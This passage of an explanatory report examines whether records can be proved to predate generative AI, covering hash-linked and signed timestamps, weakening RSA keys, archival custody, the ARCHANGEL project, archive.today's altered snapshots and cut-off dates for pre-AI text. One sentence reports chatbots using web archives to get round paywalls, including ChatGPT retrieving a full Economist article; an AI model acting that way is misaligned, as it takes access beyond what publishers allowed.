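3. Join ABCD with EFGH to get the root, and compare it with the published one.

The owner must also record whether each hash goes on the left or the right, since the order changes the result. None of the three hashes reveals anybody else's document. To add a ninth document afterwards, a forger would have to find hashes that lead from it to a root already in print, which is infeasible.

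Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for *N* documents needs log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up. That is 3 hashes for eight documents and 20 for a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the proof for a million documents takes 640 bytes. Doubling the collection to two million adds one more hash, or 32 bytes, to each proof.

### Anchoring hashes in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps, a free system that opened to the public in 2016, uses Bitcoin in place of the newspaper. The operators of Bitcoin's computers, called miners, add a block of transactions to a public record about every ten minutes. Each block begins with an 80-byte header containing the approximate time, the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions and the hash of the previous header. The blocks therefore form a linked chain of the kind Haber and Stornetta proposed, and Bitcoin's white paper cites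 their work.

Miners must do a huge amount of computation to produce each valid header. To insert a document into a block from 2015, a forger would have to redo that computation for that block and every block since.

A user of OpenTimestamps doesn't need to own any bitcoin:

1. The user's program hashes the file and sends a value based on the hash to public servers called calendars.
2. The servers combine everything that arrives within one second into a Merkle tree, and the user gets a partial proof almost at once.
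3. At intervals, a calendar puts a single hash covering all its recent trees into a Bitcoin transaction. This takes a few hours.
4. The user's program fetches the remaining steps and saves them with the proof.

The finished proof lists the joining and hashing steps that lead from the file's hash to a Bitcoin block header. Anyone with a copy of Bitcoin's headers can follow the steps and check whether they reach the right header. The proof for one of the system's sample files, a text reading "Hello World!", leads to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

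One transaction can cover any number of files, so stamping is free for users. This made it practical to stamp much of the Internet Archive's collection in 2017. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* calculates that OriginStamp, an earlier service that made one transaction a day at 5 cents each, cost less than $20 a year to run for all its users combined.

OriginStamp has since closed. Users checked a stamp by looking up that day's full list of hashes in its archive. A user who saved the list can still prove the date, but anyone who didn't has nothing to connect their file to the Bitcoin transaction. OpenTimestamps has the same weakness until the user's program fetches the rest of the proof from the calendars, which are then no longer needed.

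### How the three designs compare

| Design | Whom a checker must trust | Precision | Cost | If the operator closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed token (RFC 3161) | The authority, and everyone with access to its key | About a second | Free from some authorities, a fee from others | Old tokens stay valid if the certificate issuer records the reason |
| Linked hashes printed weekly | Nobody for the week; the company for the hour | A week from the newspaper alone | A fee | The proof works if the user kept the path to the printed hash |
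| OpenTimestamps | Bitcoin's miners as a group, but no single operator | A few hours, almost certainly within a day | Free | The proof works if the user saved all of it and copies of Bitcoin's headers survive |

A timestamp needs little precision to show that a record is older than an AI tool. People argue over which year or month image generators became convincing, so a date accurate to the day is as useful as one accurate to the second. A stockbroker disputing the order of two trades would need the more precise signed token.

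When an authority shuts down, as in the first row's closure entry, Adams and colleagues require its certificate to be revoked (withdrawn). Tokens issued before the revocation date remain valid if the published notice gives a reason such as "cessation of operation". If the certificate issuer leaves the reason blank, checkers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid, and an archive could lose the dates of a whole collection.

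### What none of them can show

No type of timestamp shows who made a file, whether its contents are true, or whether the file was new when someone stamped it. RFC 3161 forbids timestamping authorities to identify the requester in the token. Anyone with a copy of a photograph can have it stamped, so the first person to do so may not be the photographer.

A stamp also doesn't show whether its owner stamped a conflicting version. Suppose a man expects a dispute with a colleague over what she promised him. He writes two versions of their chat, one in which she agrees and one in which she refuses, and stamps both. A year later he produces the version that helps him, with a valid date from before the dispute.

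An organisation can protect itself against this suspicion by stamping a complete log. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company add the hash of every document it creates to a daily list and stamp the list each evening. Outsiders can then see how many documents the company listed on a given day, and whether any have since disappeared. This works only if the company lists every document.

### Expired certificates and stolen keys

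A signed token can lose its value when the authority's certificate expires, even if the file and the token are unchanged. Expiry doesn't make the token false, but it may make it harder to find out whether the issuer had revoked the certificate before then. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), a standard for long-term archives also known as RFC 4998, therefore requires archives to preserve the certificates and revocation lists needed to check each stamp, preferably inside the stamp itself.

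A stolen key does more damage, because the thief can sign a token with any date and it will look exactly like a genuine one. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones.

After a signing key leaks, an ordinary signature can still be trusted if a timestamp shows that it was made before the leak. A timestamp token's own date can't provide this proof, because someone who has stolen the authority's key can forge the date too. Adams and colleagues suggest two safeguards, which have to be in place before a leak. The authority can keep a log of every token it issues, so that forged ones can be spotted, or the user can get tokens from two authorities.

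### Why short keys from the past are a problem now

A forger can also get an authority's secret key by calculating it. Many authorities sign with RSA, a method whose public key includes a very large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the secret key. How hard they are to find depends largely on the length of the large number in bits, at least for someone without a new mathematical shortcut.

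Factoring records show how fast older key lengths are becoming breakable. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) describes the record factoring of an 829-bit number, which took tens of thousands of machines a few months, or about 2,700 years' work by a single processor core. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude and posted the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 years' work by one graphics processor. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the run used idle processors and was the second record in 16 days.

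Nobody should have been using 896-bit keys in 2026, but authorities once used keys that were not much longer. In 2007, Gondrom and colleagues illustrated the notes an archive might keep with an example that listed 768-bit RSA as valid until 1998 and 1024-bit RSA as valid until 2008. By the standard formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much computation as factoring RSA-896, which would be around 900 years on one graphics processor or about a month on 10,000. The true figure may now be lower. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a way to factor such keys with less computation and had also reduced the computation needed to forge signatures.

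Suppose someone in 2027 produces a photograph with a token dated 2003 and signed with a 1024-bit key. A forger who had factored the authority's key could have generated the picture with AI in 2027 and written a 2003 token whose signature passes every check. The same key would let the forger backdate any number of files, since an authority may use one key for years. Until recently, the token would have been excellent evidence that no AI made the photograph. It would still be good evidence if someone could show that it existed before such attacks became practical.

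### The warnings of December 2026

Longer keys looked safe until very recently. Ivezic explained in September why ordinary computers still could not break 2048-bit RSA, and Kovacs reported in November that such keys remained secure. Both wrote before 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They are not publishing their methods.

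They did not name the affected systems either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Elliptic curves are the main alternative to RSA for signatures, so together they account for nearly all the tokens that authorities have signed.

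The NSA, which secures US government communications, had already urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected attacks to improve. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves anyway, so the discoveries bring forward a problem archives would have faced later.

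According to Anthropic, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examines a separate, new quantum attack on the mathematics behind several of those standards. The group concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach, but it expected improvements. It advised organisations to continue the transition, to combine methods that rest on different mathematics and to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one method. A timestamping authority could combine methods by signing each token with two unrelated ones, so that a forger would have to break both.

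### Why linked hashes age differently

Linked timestamps have no secret key that someone could steal or calculate. Haber and Stornetta remarked that their scheme fixes the time without relying on signatures. A hash printed in a 1996 newspaper would remain in print even if RSA were broken. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to control who can spend coins, so breaking them could let thieves empty accounts and might cause the currency to collapse. The timestamp proofs would still work as long as people kept the block headers, which take up only about 4 megabytes a year.

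Linked stamps depend on the hash function instead. A stolen key damages one authority's tokens, but a broken hash function would damage every stamp that relied on it. Haber and Stornetta warned that such a break would call all earlier timestamps into question, whereas electronic payments completed before a break would still stand.

How serious a break in a hash function is depends on what it allows. In 2017 researchers showed that it was feasible to produce two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a widely used hash function. *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* concludes that stamps on SHA-1 hashes no longer prove as much as they did. A forger could prepare such a pair, stamp the shared hash and decide later which file to show. But the forger has to make both files before stamping, so the date is still correct for each.

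To pass off a newly generated picture as the file behind a hash stamped in 2003, a forger would need to make a new file that matches the existing hash. That is far harder than making two files that share a hash, which is what the 2017 result achieved. So an old SHA-1 stamp is still better evidence of a file's age than of which version its owner had. A forger who designed the original hash to allow a later swap would have an easier task, though still a very hard one.

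Haber and Stornetta also noted that a forged file must make sense as well as match the timestamped hash. They estimated that only one string in 128^*N* of length *N* is acceptable English text, so random changes to a letter's text would soon be noticeable. Photographs have less of this protection, because a forger can change many pixels slightly or hide data in parts of the file that image viewers don't display.

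Some indirect evidence suggests that the December discoveries do not affect the hash functions now in use. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature methods, relies only on hash functions, including SHA-256, which OpenTimestamps also uses. The security of SLH-DSA and the date of an old stamp both depend on the difficulty of finding data that matches a given hash. If the standards are sound, as Anthropic stated, that difficulty remains. A quantum computer would reduce the number of attempts needed from about 2^256 to about 2^128, which is still out of reach.

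### Renewing a stamp before it fails

Bayer and colleagues explained why a timestamp can still be trusted after the method that produced it becomes insecure, if somebody stamps it again before then. Suppose an authority issued a token in 2004 with a 1024-bit key, and an archive stamped the document and the token together in 2009 by a stronger method. Forging tokens with 1024-bit keys became practical only after 2009. The new stamp proves that the 2004 token existed in 2009, when only the authority could have made it, so a reader can still believe the 2004 date.

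To renew a timestamp, the archive has to stamp the document and the old token together. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping only the old token, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. The old token contains only the document's old hash. If that hash function fails, several files may match the token, and a new stamp on the token would not show which is the original. Stamping both ties the document itself to a new hash.

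Gondrom and colleagues set out two procedures for archives to renew timestamps, one of which takes far more work than the other. If only the signature method is ageing, the archive can timestamp the old timestamp without rereading the documents. A Merkle tree of a million files covered by one timestamp then needs only one new stamp. If the hash function is ageing, the archive has to read all million files again, hash them with a new function, combine each result with a hash of that file's earlier stamps and build a new tree. If the files are photographs of 5 megabytes each, this means reading 5 terabytes.

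A reader then checks the stamps in order. Each must have been valid when the next was added, and only the newest must be valid today. If the archive missed a renewal, the chain breaks there. If a collection has tokens from 2004 but the archive first re-stamps them in 2027, its secure date is 2027 unless other evidence shows that the tokens are older. A 2027 date is almost no help in distinguishing the collection from AI-made material.

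It is hard to know how soon a timestamp must be renewed. Gondrom and colleagues, who had in mind records that people must keep for 30 years or more, leave it to the archive or the owner to watch for news that a method is weakening. This assumes the news is public, but Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Somebody else may also have found the weaknesses earlier, since they have always existed. A court in 2035 may have to decide whether an RSA token renewed in 2027 was renewed soon enough, and later renewals will leave more room for doubt.

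Getting tokens from two authorities protects an archive if one authority's key is stolen, but if both use RSA, a mathematical shortcut for breaking RSA would defeat both tokens. Combining a signed token with a hash-linked stamp is safer, because a forger would need unrelated breakthroughs to fake the two.

Renewing everything now would be cheap for an owner who still has the files. The photo agency in the earlier example could put its whole collection, with the 2015 tokens, into one Merkle tree and anchor the root in Bitcoin overnight. But most old stamps have no owner keeping track of them. If a photographer died in 2019 and left a drive of stamped pictures in a cupboard, nobody is renewing the tokens on it. If the photographer used OpenTimestamps and saved the finished proofs, the proofs don't need renewing until SHA-256 weakens.

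## Can archives vouch for records that were never timestamped?

Hardly any record made before the 2010s has a trusted timestamp from its own time. The best evidence of age for a 1950 ministry letter or a 2005 council video is usually an archive's account of where the record came from and who has held it since. That account can support a much earlier date than any timestamp added now, but it depends on how honest the record's holders were and how carefully they kept their lists.

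### Custody, order and form

Hilary Jenkinson of the Public Record Office in London gave the classic argument for trusting archives in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). He reserved the word "archives" for documents that an office drew up or used in its business and then kept for its own reference, in its own custody or that of its legitimate successors. He argued that the clerks who wrote such papers were not writing for historians, and that if each keeper had passed the papers to the next without a break, outsiders with a motive to alter them had no chance to.

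The American archivist T. R. Schellenberg objected in *Modern Archives* (1956) that nobody could prove an unbroken line of custody for the huge, haphazard files of a modern government. Even proven custody guarantees less than Jenkinson hoped, since somebody changed the date on the Lincoln pardon while the US National Archives held it.

Archivists also keep each office's records together and, where they can, in the order the office gave them. A real incoming letter usually leaves traces elsewhere, such as a number in the register of post, a draft reply in the next folder or the sender's copy in another city. Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, calls this link between related records the archival bond. A forger who wants a letter to survive a careful check has to forge the related records too. Without such links, finding a letter in the right box is weak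 evidence that it is genuine, as the papers planted at Kew showed.

Diplomatics, the study of a document's form, grew out of a quarrel over monastery charters. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck cast doubt on many early medieval charters, including some that belonged to the abbey of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which compared charters to work out which scripts, seals, opening formulas and styles of dating were normal for each period and office. A charter that didn't match the norms for its supposed office was suspect. Madden used much the same method on JSTOR's page footers in the Wright case.

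Generative AI weakens part of this method. A model given enough of a ministry's letters can probably copy their layout and phrasing better than most human forgers, but it can't add an entry to a register that another institution holds. Checking a record against related records should therefore be more reliable than checking its form, though it takes longer and works only if those records have survived.

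From 1989 Duranti argued that diplomatics could also apply to modern and electronic records. She went on to direct InterPARES, an international research programme on keeping electronic records authentic, which began in 1999. InterPARES distinguishes between presuming that a record is authentic and verifying it. An archivist may presume it if the office that made the record can show, for example, who had permission to create and change files, how it guarded against loss and corruption, and which of several copies it treated as the official one. The more of these conditions the office met, the stronger the presumption. If the presumption is weak, the archivist has to verify the record by other means, such as comparing it with copies held elsewhere.

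Such a presumption is a judgement about how an office kept its records. It is reasonable for the minutes of a council that kept orderly records, but it would have been no use for Craig Wright's files, which, by his own account, dozens of staff could open.

### A digital file from transfer to use

Suppose a city council sends its 2009 committee papers and meeting videos to the county archive in 2026. Practice varies, but a well-run archive would take roughly the following steps, several of which could expose a false item.

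1. Before accepting the files, the archivist asks who made them, on what system, and who could edit them. A video that nobody at the council can connect to a meeting or a camera would stand out here.
2. The council sends a list of the files with a hash for each, and the archive recomputes the hashes on arrival. A mismatch exposes a change on the way, and a file missing from the list exposes an addition. A forgery that was already in the council's folder passes.
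3. The archivist writes an accession record, which gives the date, the source and a description of what arrived. If someone later "finds" a sensational memo in the collection, this record can refute it, provided that it lists single files. Many accession records list only boxes or folders.
4. A program identifies each file's format. DROID, which the UK National Archives developed, reads the data inside the file and ignores its name. A "2009" file in a format from 2015 needs an explanation, though the innocent one is that somebody opened and saved it again.
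5. The archive stores copies in more than one place and recomputes their hashes at intervals. This is fixity checking, and it exposes changes made since the files arrived.
6. When a format becomes obsolete, the archive converts the files. A converted file has a new hash, so anyone who slipped in a change at this point would leave a file that passes every later check. The archive needs to keep the original and record how it made the new version.
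7. A reader asks for a copy. If the archive published its hashes, the reader can check that the copy matches what the archive received.

The archivist's questions and the format check are the main chances to catch a forgery that arrived with the council's files. The hashes prove that the files have not changed since 2026, but the videos' 2009 date still depends on the council's word and on whatever its neighbouring records confirm.

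Fixity checking can also miss tampering if the archive keeps its list of hashes on the same system as the files, because an employee who can replace a file can replace its hash as well. Libraries get round this by keeping independent copies. In LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), a system that began at Stanford University, computers at many libraries compare hashes of the same journal and repair any copy that differs from the rest. This works for publications because many libraries hold them, but the council's videos exist in only one archive.

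### ARCHANGEL

An archive that can't share its files can still share their hashes. ARCHANGEL, a two-year research project, tested this with the UK National Archives, the University of Surrey and the Open Data Institute. *ARCHANGEL* (Collomosse, Bui and colleagues, 2018) proposes a blockchain that several archives maintain together. It works like Bitcoin's, except that only authorised archives can add entries. When an archive takes in a document, it adds a public entry with the document's hash, an identifier and notes such as the date of deposit. A majority of the archives would have to collude to falsify an entry, which the researchers thought unlikely among the national archives of different countries.

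The best example is evidence given to public inquiries, such as the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War. The National Archives can keep this evidence closed for most of a century. If the archive publishes a closed paper's hash on deposit, then once the paper is opened, readers can check that nobody has rewritten it since, without having to trust the archivists who held it.

Thirteen specialists from government, commercial law and university research data tried the prototype for an hour. They liked being able to prove that a record had not changed since it arrived, and noted that the UK had no case law on verifying digital documents in archives. The session was meant to start a discussion, so it is weak evidence on whether archives could run such a system for decades.

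The prototype used ordinary hashes, which fail as soon as an archive converts a file. Bui, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in a second paper titled *ARCHANGEL*, tackled this for video. They wanted a code that stays nearly the same when the format changes and shifts when the content does. The system works as follows:

1. For each video, a program makes about 50 converted versions in various formats and qualities.
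2. It trains neural networks on that one video, one for the pictures and one for the sound. The networks learn to give each 30-second block nearly the same code in every converted version, and different codes to different blocks.
3. The largest difference found between honest versions becomes the tolerance.
4. The archive puts the codes and the tolerance on the blockchain, with an ordinary hash of the networks so that nobody can swap them.
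5. To check a copy years later, the archive runs it through the stored networks. If any block differs by more than the tolerance, the system reports tampering and shows roughly where.

The team tested 33 videos: television coverage of the 1992 Olympics, more recent sports clips and seven court hearings. From each video they made 100 copies with one to ten seconds cut out, 100 with one to ten seconds replaced by noise, and ten that were converted without tampering. The system caught 93% of the altered copies of court hearings, 82% of those of recent sports clips and 76% of those of the Olympics coverage.

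These are good results for recordings that can run to two hours, but they don't cover the forgeries that matter most in a courtroom. The system was reliable for changes of about three seconds or more and struggled below two, while removing the word "not" from a witness's answer changes well under a second of audio. Bui and colleagues also replaced sections with white noise, which no forger would use, and did not test a sentence in a cloned voice, which would resemble the original far more closely.

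False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. In a test on 12 of the videos, using the pictures without the sound, the system wrongly flagged about 4.5% of honest conversions. At that rate, an archive that converted 10,000 videos nobody had tampered with would get about 450 false alarms. Sound improved detection overall, so the full system might do better. A reader told that a video had failed the check should still suspect the conversion before tampering.

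The trial ran across the national archives of the UK, Norway and Estonia, each with one computer that approved new blocks. Four more such computers were on the network for debugging and control, so the archives held three of the seven votes. The reason for using a blockchain was that the archives were independent of one another, but that independence did not yet provide any protection. A limit on entry size also restricted videos to about four hours.

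For most archives, it is cheaper to keep the original file with its exact hash, publish that hash somewhere outside their control, and record every conversion. ARCHANGEL's video codes are worth using mainly where an archive has discarded the original or can no longer play it. Either method provides evidence only from the day of deposit. Bui and colleagues state that they assume video is authentic when it arrives, so a deepfake in the council's transfer would get a valid entry.

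### archive.today and the altered snapshots

Web archives collect pages themselves instead of having creators transfer them. The archive's software visits an address, saves what it receives and notes the time. The evidence that a page once had certain content is the operator's word that the software saved it.

archive.today, which opened in 2012, saves pages on request. Its operator is anonymous. It was nevertheless an important source: in 2023 researchers at the University of Amsterdam found that it accounted for 44% of the archived links in a set of fact-checks about the war in Ukraine, against 29% for the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive runs.

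In January 2026 archive.today began using a script on one of its pages to make visitors' browsers send repeated requests to Jani Patokallio's blog, to overwhelm it. Patokallio had written in 2023 about who might be behind the site. Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, a report for Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes how editors of the English Wikipedia opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the site. The main argument for keeping the links was that many sources survived nowhere else.

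On 18 February, editors found that some pages saved on archive.today had been altered after capture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, somebody had replaced a name with Patokallio's in snapshots of another person's blog post, making it look as if he had written comments there. The operator later reversed the changes, but an editor had already posted links to archived copies of the altered pages, so the evidence did not depend on archive.today keeping it.

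The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to remove the links and eventually block new ones. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reported more than 695,000 links on around 400,000 pages. Editors could link to the original page if it was still online, or to a copy in another archive. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be over 100,000.

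One editor complained afterwards that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering, based on a single case in unusual circumstances. The complaint is fair about frequency, since nobody showed that the operator had altered anything unconnected with this feud, and the great majority of the site's hundreds of millions of pages are probably accurate. But readers can't tell which ones, because the site gave outsiders no hashes from the time of capture, so a few altered pages reduced the value of all the rest. With those hashes, editors could have checked each snapshot and kept the sound ones.

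A doubtful snapshot can still be a sensible lead, though a lead is much weaker than proof. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's article pointed out that people searching for lost material use old snapshots to find out what to look for elsewhere.

### What protects a Wayback Machine snapshot

The Internet Archive is a nonprofit library with named staff and public rules, and has been saving web pages since 1996. Its reputation gives it a strong reason not to alter them. But it is also a single operator, and people have had to take its word in disputes over its pages. In December 2017 lawyers for the American broadcaster Joy Reid asked it to take down snapshots of her old blog, saying that some posts were fraudulent. The Archive looked for signs of tampering in the Wayback Machine, found none and declined. The snapshots disappeared anyway, because somebody added an instruction to the live blog excluding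 the Wayback Machine, and the Archive's software applied it automatically. When attackers stole the details of 31 million of the Archive's user accounts in October 2024, the public again relied mostly on its assurance that its collections were safe.

An honest archive can also show a page that never existed. A web page consists of many files, such as text, pictures and scripts, and the archive may have saved them on different days. If the Wayback Machine has no copy of a picture from the right date, it shows the copy closest to that date. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could use this and similar gaps to change what a visitor saw in some old snapshots without breaking into the archive. Some snapshots also loaded pieces from the live web.

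The Archive has since fixed much of this problem. In October 2017 it added a feature that lists when it captured each element of a page and how far that date is from the page's own. It also instructs browsers not to load material from outside the archive when they display a snapshot. Snapshots still mix dates, however. The date at the top belongs to the main page, and a picture on it may be months or years newer. Anyone who uses a 2015 snapshot to show that a photograph predates image generators should look up the photograph's own capture date.

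### Publishers shut the crawlers out

Since late 2025, news publishers have been closing their sites to the Wayback Machine. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reported that 241 news sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Archive's four crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cited a May 2026 count by Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, of more than 340 local news outlets that limited the Archive's access. The two counts cover different sets of sites, so comparing them doesn't show growth. heise online's *Fighting AI training* noted that European media were also on the list.

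According to Fortune (2026), the publishers' reason is that they fear technology companies will train AI models on snapshots of articles that the companies could not lawfully copy directly from the publishers. Nicholas Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but said that whatever goes into it would also reach the big AI companies and many smaller ones.

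The Internet Archive says on a help page about the dispute that it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls it "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. The page describes the publishers' concerns as unfounded and cites the Nieman Lab journalist Andrew Deck. Deck's claim was narrower. He said that many publishers were acting pre-emptively and that none could point to direct evidence that an AI company had taken their work through the Wayback Machine. There is some evidence for the general worry. In 2025 the journalist Henk van Ess found chatbots using web archives to get round paywalls, and ChatGPT once retrieved a whole article from The Economist through archive.today.

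When publishers block the Internet Archive, it becomes harder to show later what a page said. The help page cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study, which found that about a quarter of the web pages it sampled from the previous decade had vanished. It also cites an analysis by the Archive's own data scientist, Sawood Alam, which found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. So of every 100 pages, about 25 are gone, and the Archive can supply only about four of those. Graham recalled a senior researcher at The New York Times, which is among the publishers blocking the Archive, saying that it held material the paper could not find in its own archives.

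An outside copy of an article can settle a dispute about what it said, but the publisher's own archive can't, because the publisher could have edited it. A newspaper that wants to keep its text from AI companies could still timestamp a hash of each article on the day it appears, but the hash would prove what the article said only if somebody had kept the text.

Publishers are also starting to block crawlers other than the Archive's. Deck (2026) reported in November, in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, that many publishers were responding to bot traffic that now rivals traffic from human readers. A default ban on all bots also keeps out an archive's crawler unless the publisher makes an exception.

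### Guidance for archivists in 2026

When AI-made material began to reach film and sound archives, archivists lacked established standards for validating provenance, according to a notice for a session at the 2026 IASA-BAAC conference of audiovisual archivists. The Trust in Archives Initiative, which associations of film archivists and archival producers founded in 2025, was trying to fill this gap. Its *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes a toolkit that includes questions for judging whether material is authentic before an archive accepts it, agreed terms for describing AI-generated and AI-altered content, and model licences.

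Asking questions before accepting a record is the right place to start, because later checks mostly confirm that a file has not changed since it arrived. Asking also costs little. Bedoya Huerta (2026), presenting the initiative's work, stressed decisions that archives can make now, before expensive provenance systems are widely available, and documentation that small archives can manage. Questions help less with recordings from a collector who has died, because the heirs may not know where they came from. The honest catalogue entry is then "source unknown before 2026".

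Governments also have to decide what to keep. The US National Archives and Records Administration addressed this in August in a memo to federal agencies, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the guidance rejects a single rule for every case. Under the memo, using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record, but the system's output may become one if the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or puts it into an official system.

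Under the memo, agencies may also destroy some AI-related records early, including "intermediary" ones, which they may discard once the next version exists. A model's first draft of a policy paper could count as intermediary. The final paper would then reach the archive with an unbroken chain of custody, but a historian in 2060 might have no way to tell which of its sentences an official wrote.

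## How much pre-AI material can still be proved to be pre-AI?

Convincing AI generation became possible at different times for different media, and each medium has two plausible cut-off dates, years apart. The earlier is when researchers or hobbyists first got convincing results with a narrow range of subjects, and the later is when anybody could generate almost anything.

### A cut-off for each medium

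| Medium | First convincing results, within limits | General tools open to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2, for short passages | November 2022: ChatGPT |
| Still images | Late 2017: Nvidia's invented portraits | Summer 2022: Midjourney and Stable Diffusion |
| Voice | December 2017: Google's Tacotron 2 | January 2023: ElevenLabs |
| Video | Late 2017: face swaps, the original "deepfakes" | 2024: OpenAI's Sora and its rivals |

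The cutoff date depends on what the record contains. No image generator in 2020 could have made a sharp photograph of a crowded street, but one could have made a passport-style portrait. Tacotron 2's output sounded almost as natural as a professional recording, but the system was trained on about 24 hours of one woman's speech. In 2018 a forger might have been able to imitate a much-recorded politician this way, but could hardly have imitated a private person from two voicemails.

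The boundary is least clear for text. People who build detectors for AI writing need samples that a person certainly wrote, and they have chosen different cutoff dates. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, accepts anything published before January 2022 if two independent methods confirm the date. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) sets its cutoff at November 2022.

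An early date does not prove that a human wrote a text. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) relies on a collection of web pages compiled in 2019, on the reasoning that no algorithm could have generated text of that age. But Pant (2025) points out in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* that the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015, though these were nothing like the output of a modern language model.

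A cut-off of November 2022 is riskiest for marketing copy. The human-written sample in *SlopShape* (2026) is 2,250 company blog posts that the Wayback Machine captured from 2008 to 2022, three-quarters of them in 2020 or later. By 2021, start-ups such as Jasper and Copy.ai were selling tools built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that wrote this kind of post, so a few of the 2,250 may be machine-written.

For the web as a whole, January 2022 works well as a cut-off for pre-AI material. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages that a web archive had saved between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two. Someone counting words or training a detector can ignore contamination at that level. For a court with one disputed letter from 2021, the safe cut-off is 2019, because one of the parties may have had access to GPT-3.

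### What fixed older material in time

Before the web, most proof of a text's date came from print. A newspaper sent out thousands of copies on one day, and many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of everything they print with a national library. These copies make a printed article as hard to backdate as Surety's weekly hashes.

AI researchers now train some language models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its training data was 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…*. In a similar project, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), scans of old books contained later material, such as library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about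 donors, which the developers filtered out to keep modern knowledge out of the model. A historian would want to keep these additions because they are evidence of who held the book.

The largest dated collection of web text is probably Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has saved copies of public pages since 2008 and now does so about once a month. Visokay and colleagues found that each crawl since 2019 holds, on average, 1.59 billion pages with a usable amount of text. Thirty of those crawls predate 2022, for a total of very roughly 48 billion captures, many of them of the same pages. AI developers and universities have been downloading the crawls for years, so if someone altered an old crawl, it would no longer match their copies. Archive.today's snapshots lacked this protection.

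Common Crawl covers only part of what people might want to date. It saves mainly text, so it is little help with photographs or video, and it can't reach private letters. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled Common Crawl's English-language pages for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* According to Pew's notes on the method, sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented, and only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a publication date in their code. For the rest, the capture date is the only one available, and it is safer anyway because the publisher doesn't control it.

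Scholarly databases date almost everything, but the copy a reader downloads may be new. The PNAS abstracts came from OpenAlex, a bibliographic database that stores each abstract as a list of words and their positions. The researchers rebuilt 34,925 abstracts from a copy of the database dated 30 March 2026. A hash of the rebuilt text would not prove that the text existed in 2009. The evidence for that date is the copies of the journal held by libraries that have no connection with OpenAlex.

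### 750 million files in one Bitcoin transaction

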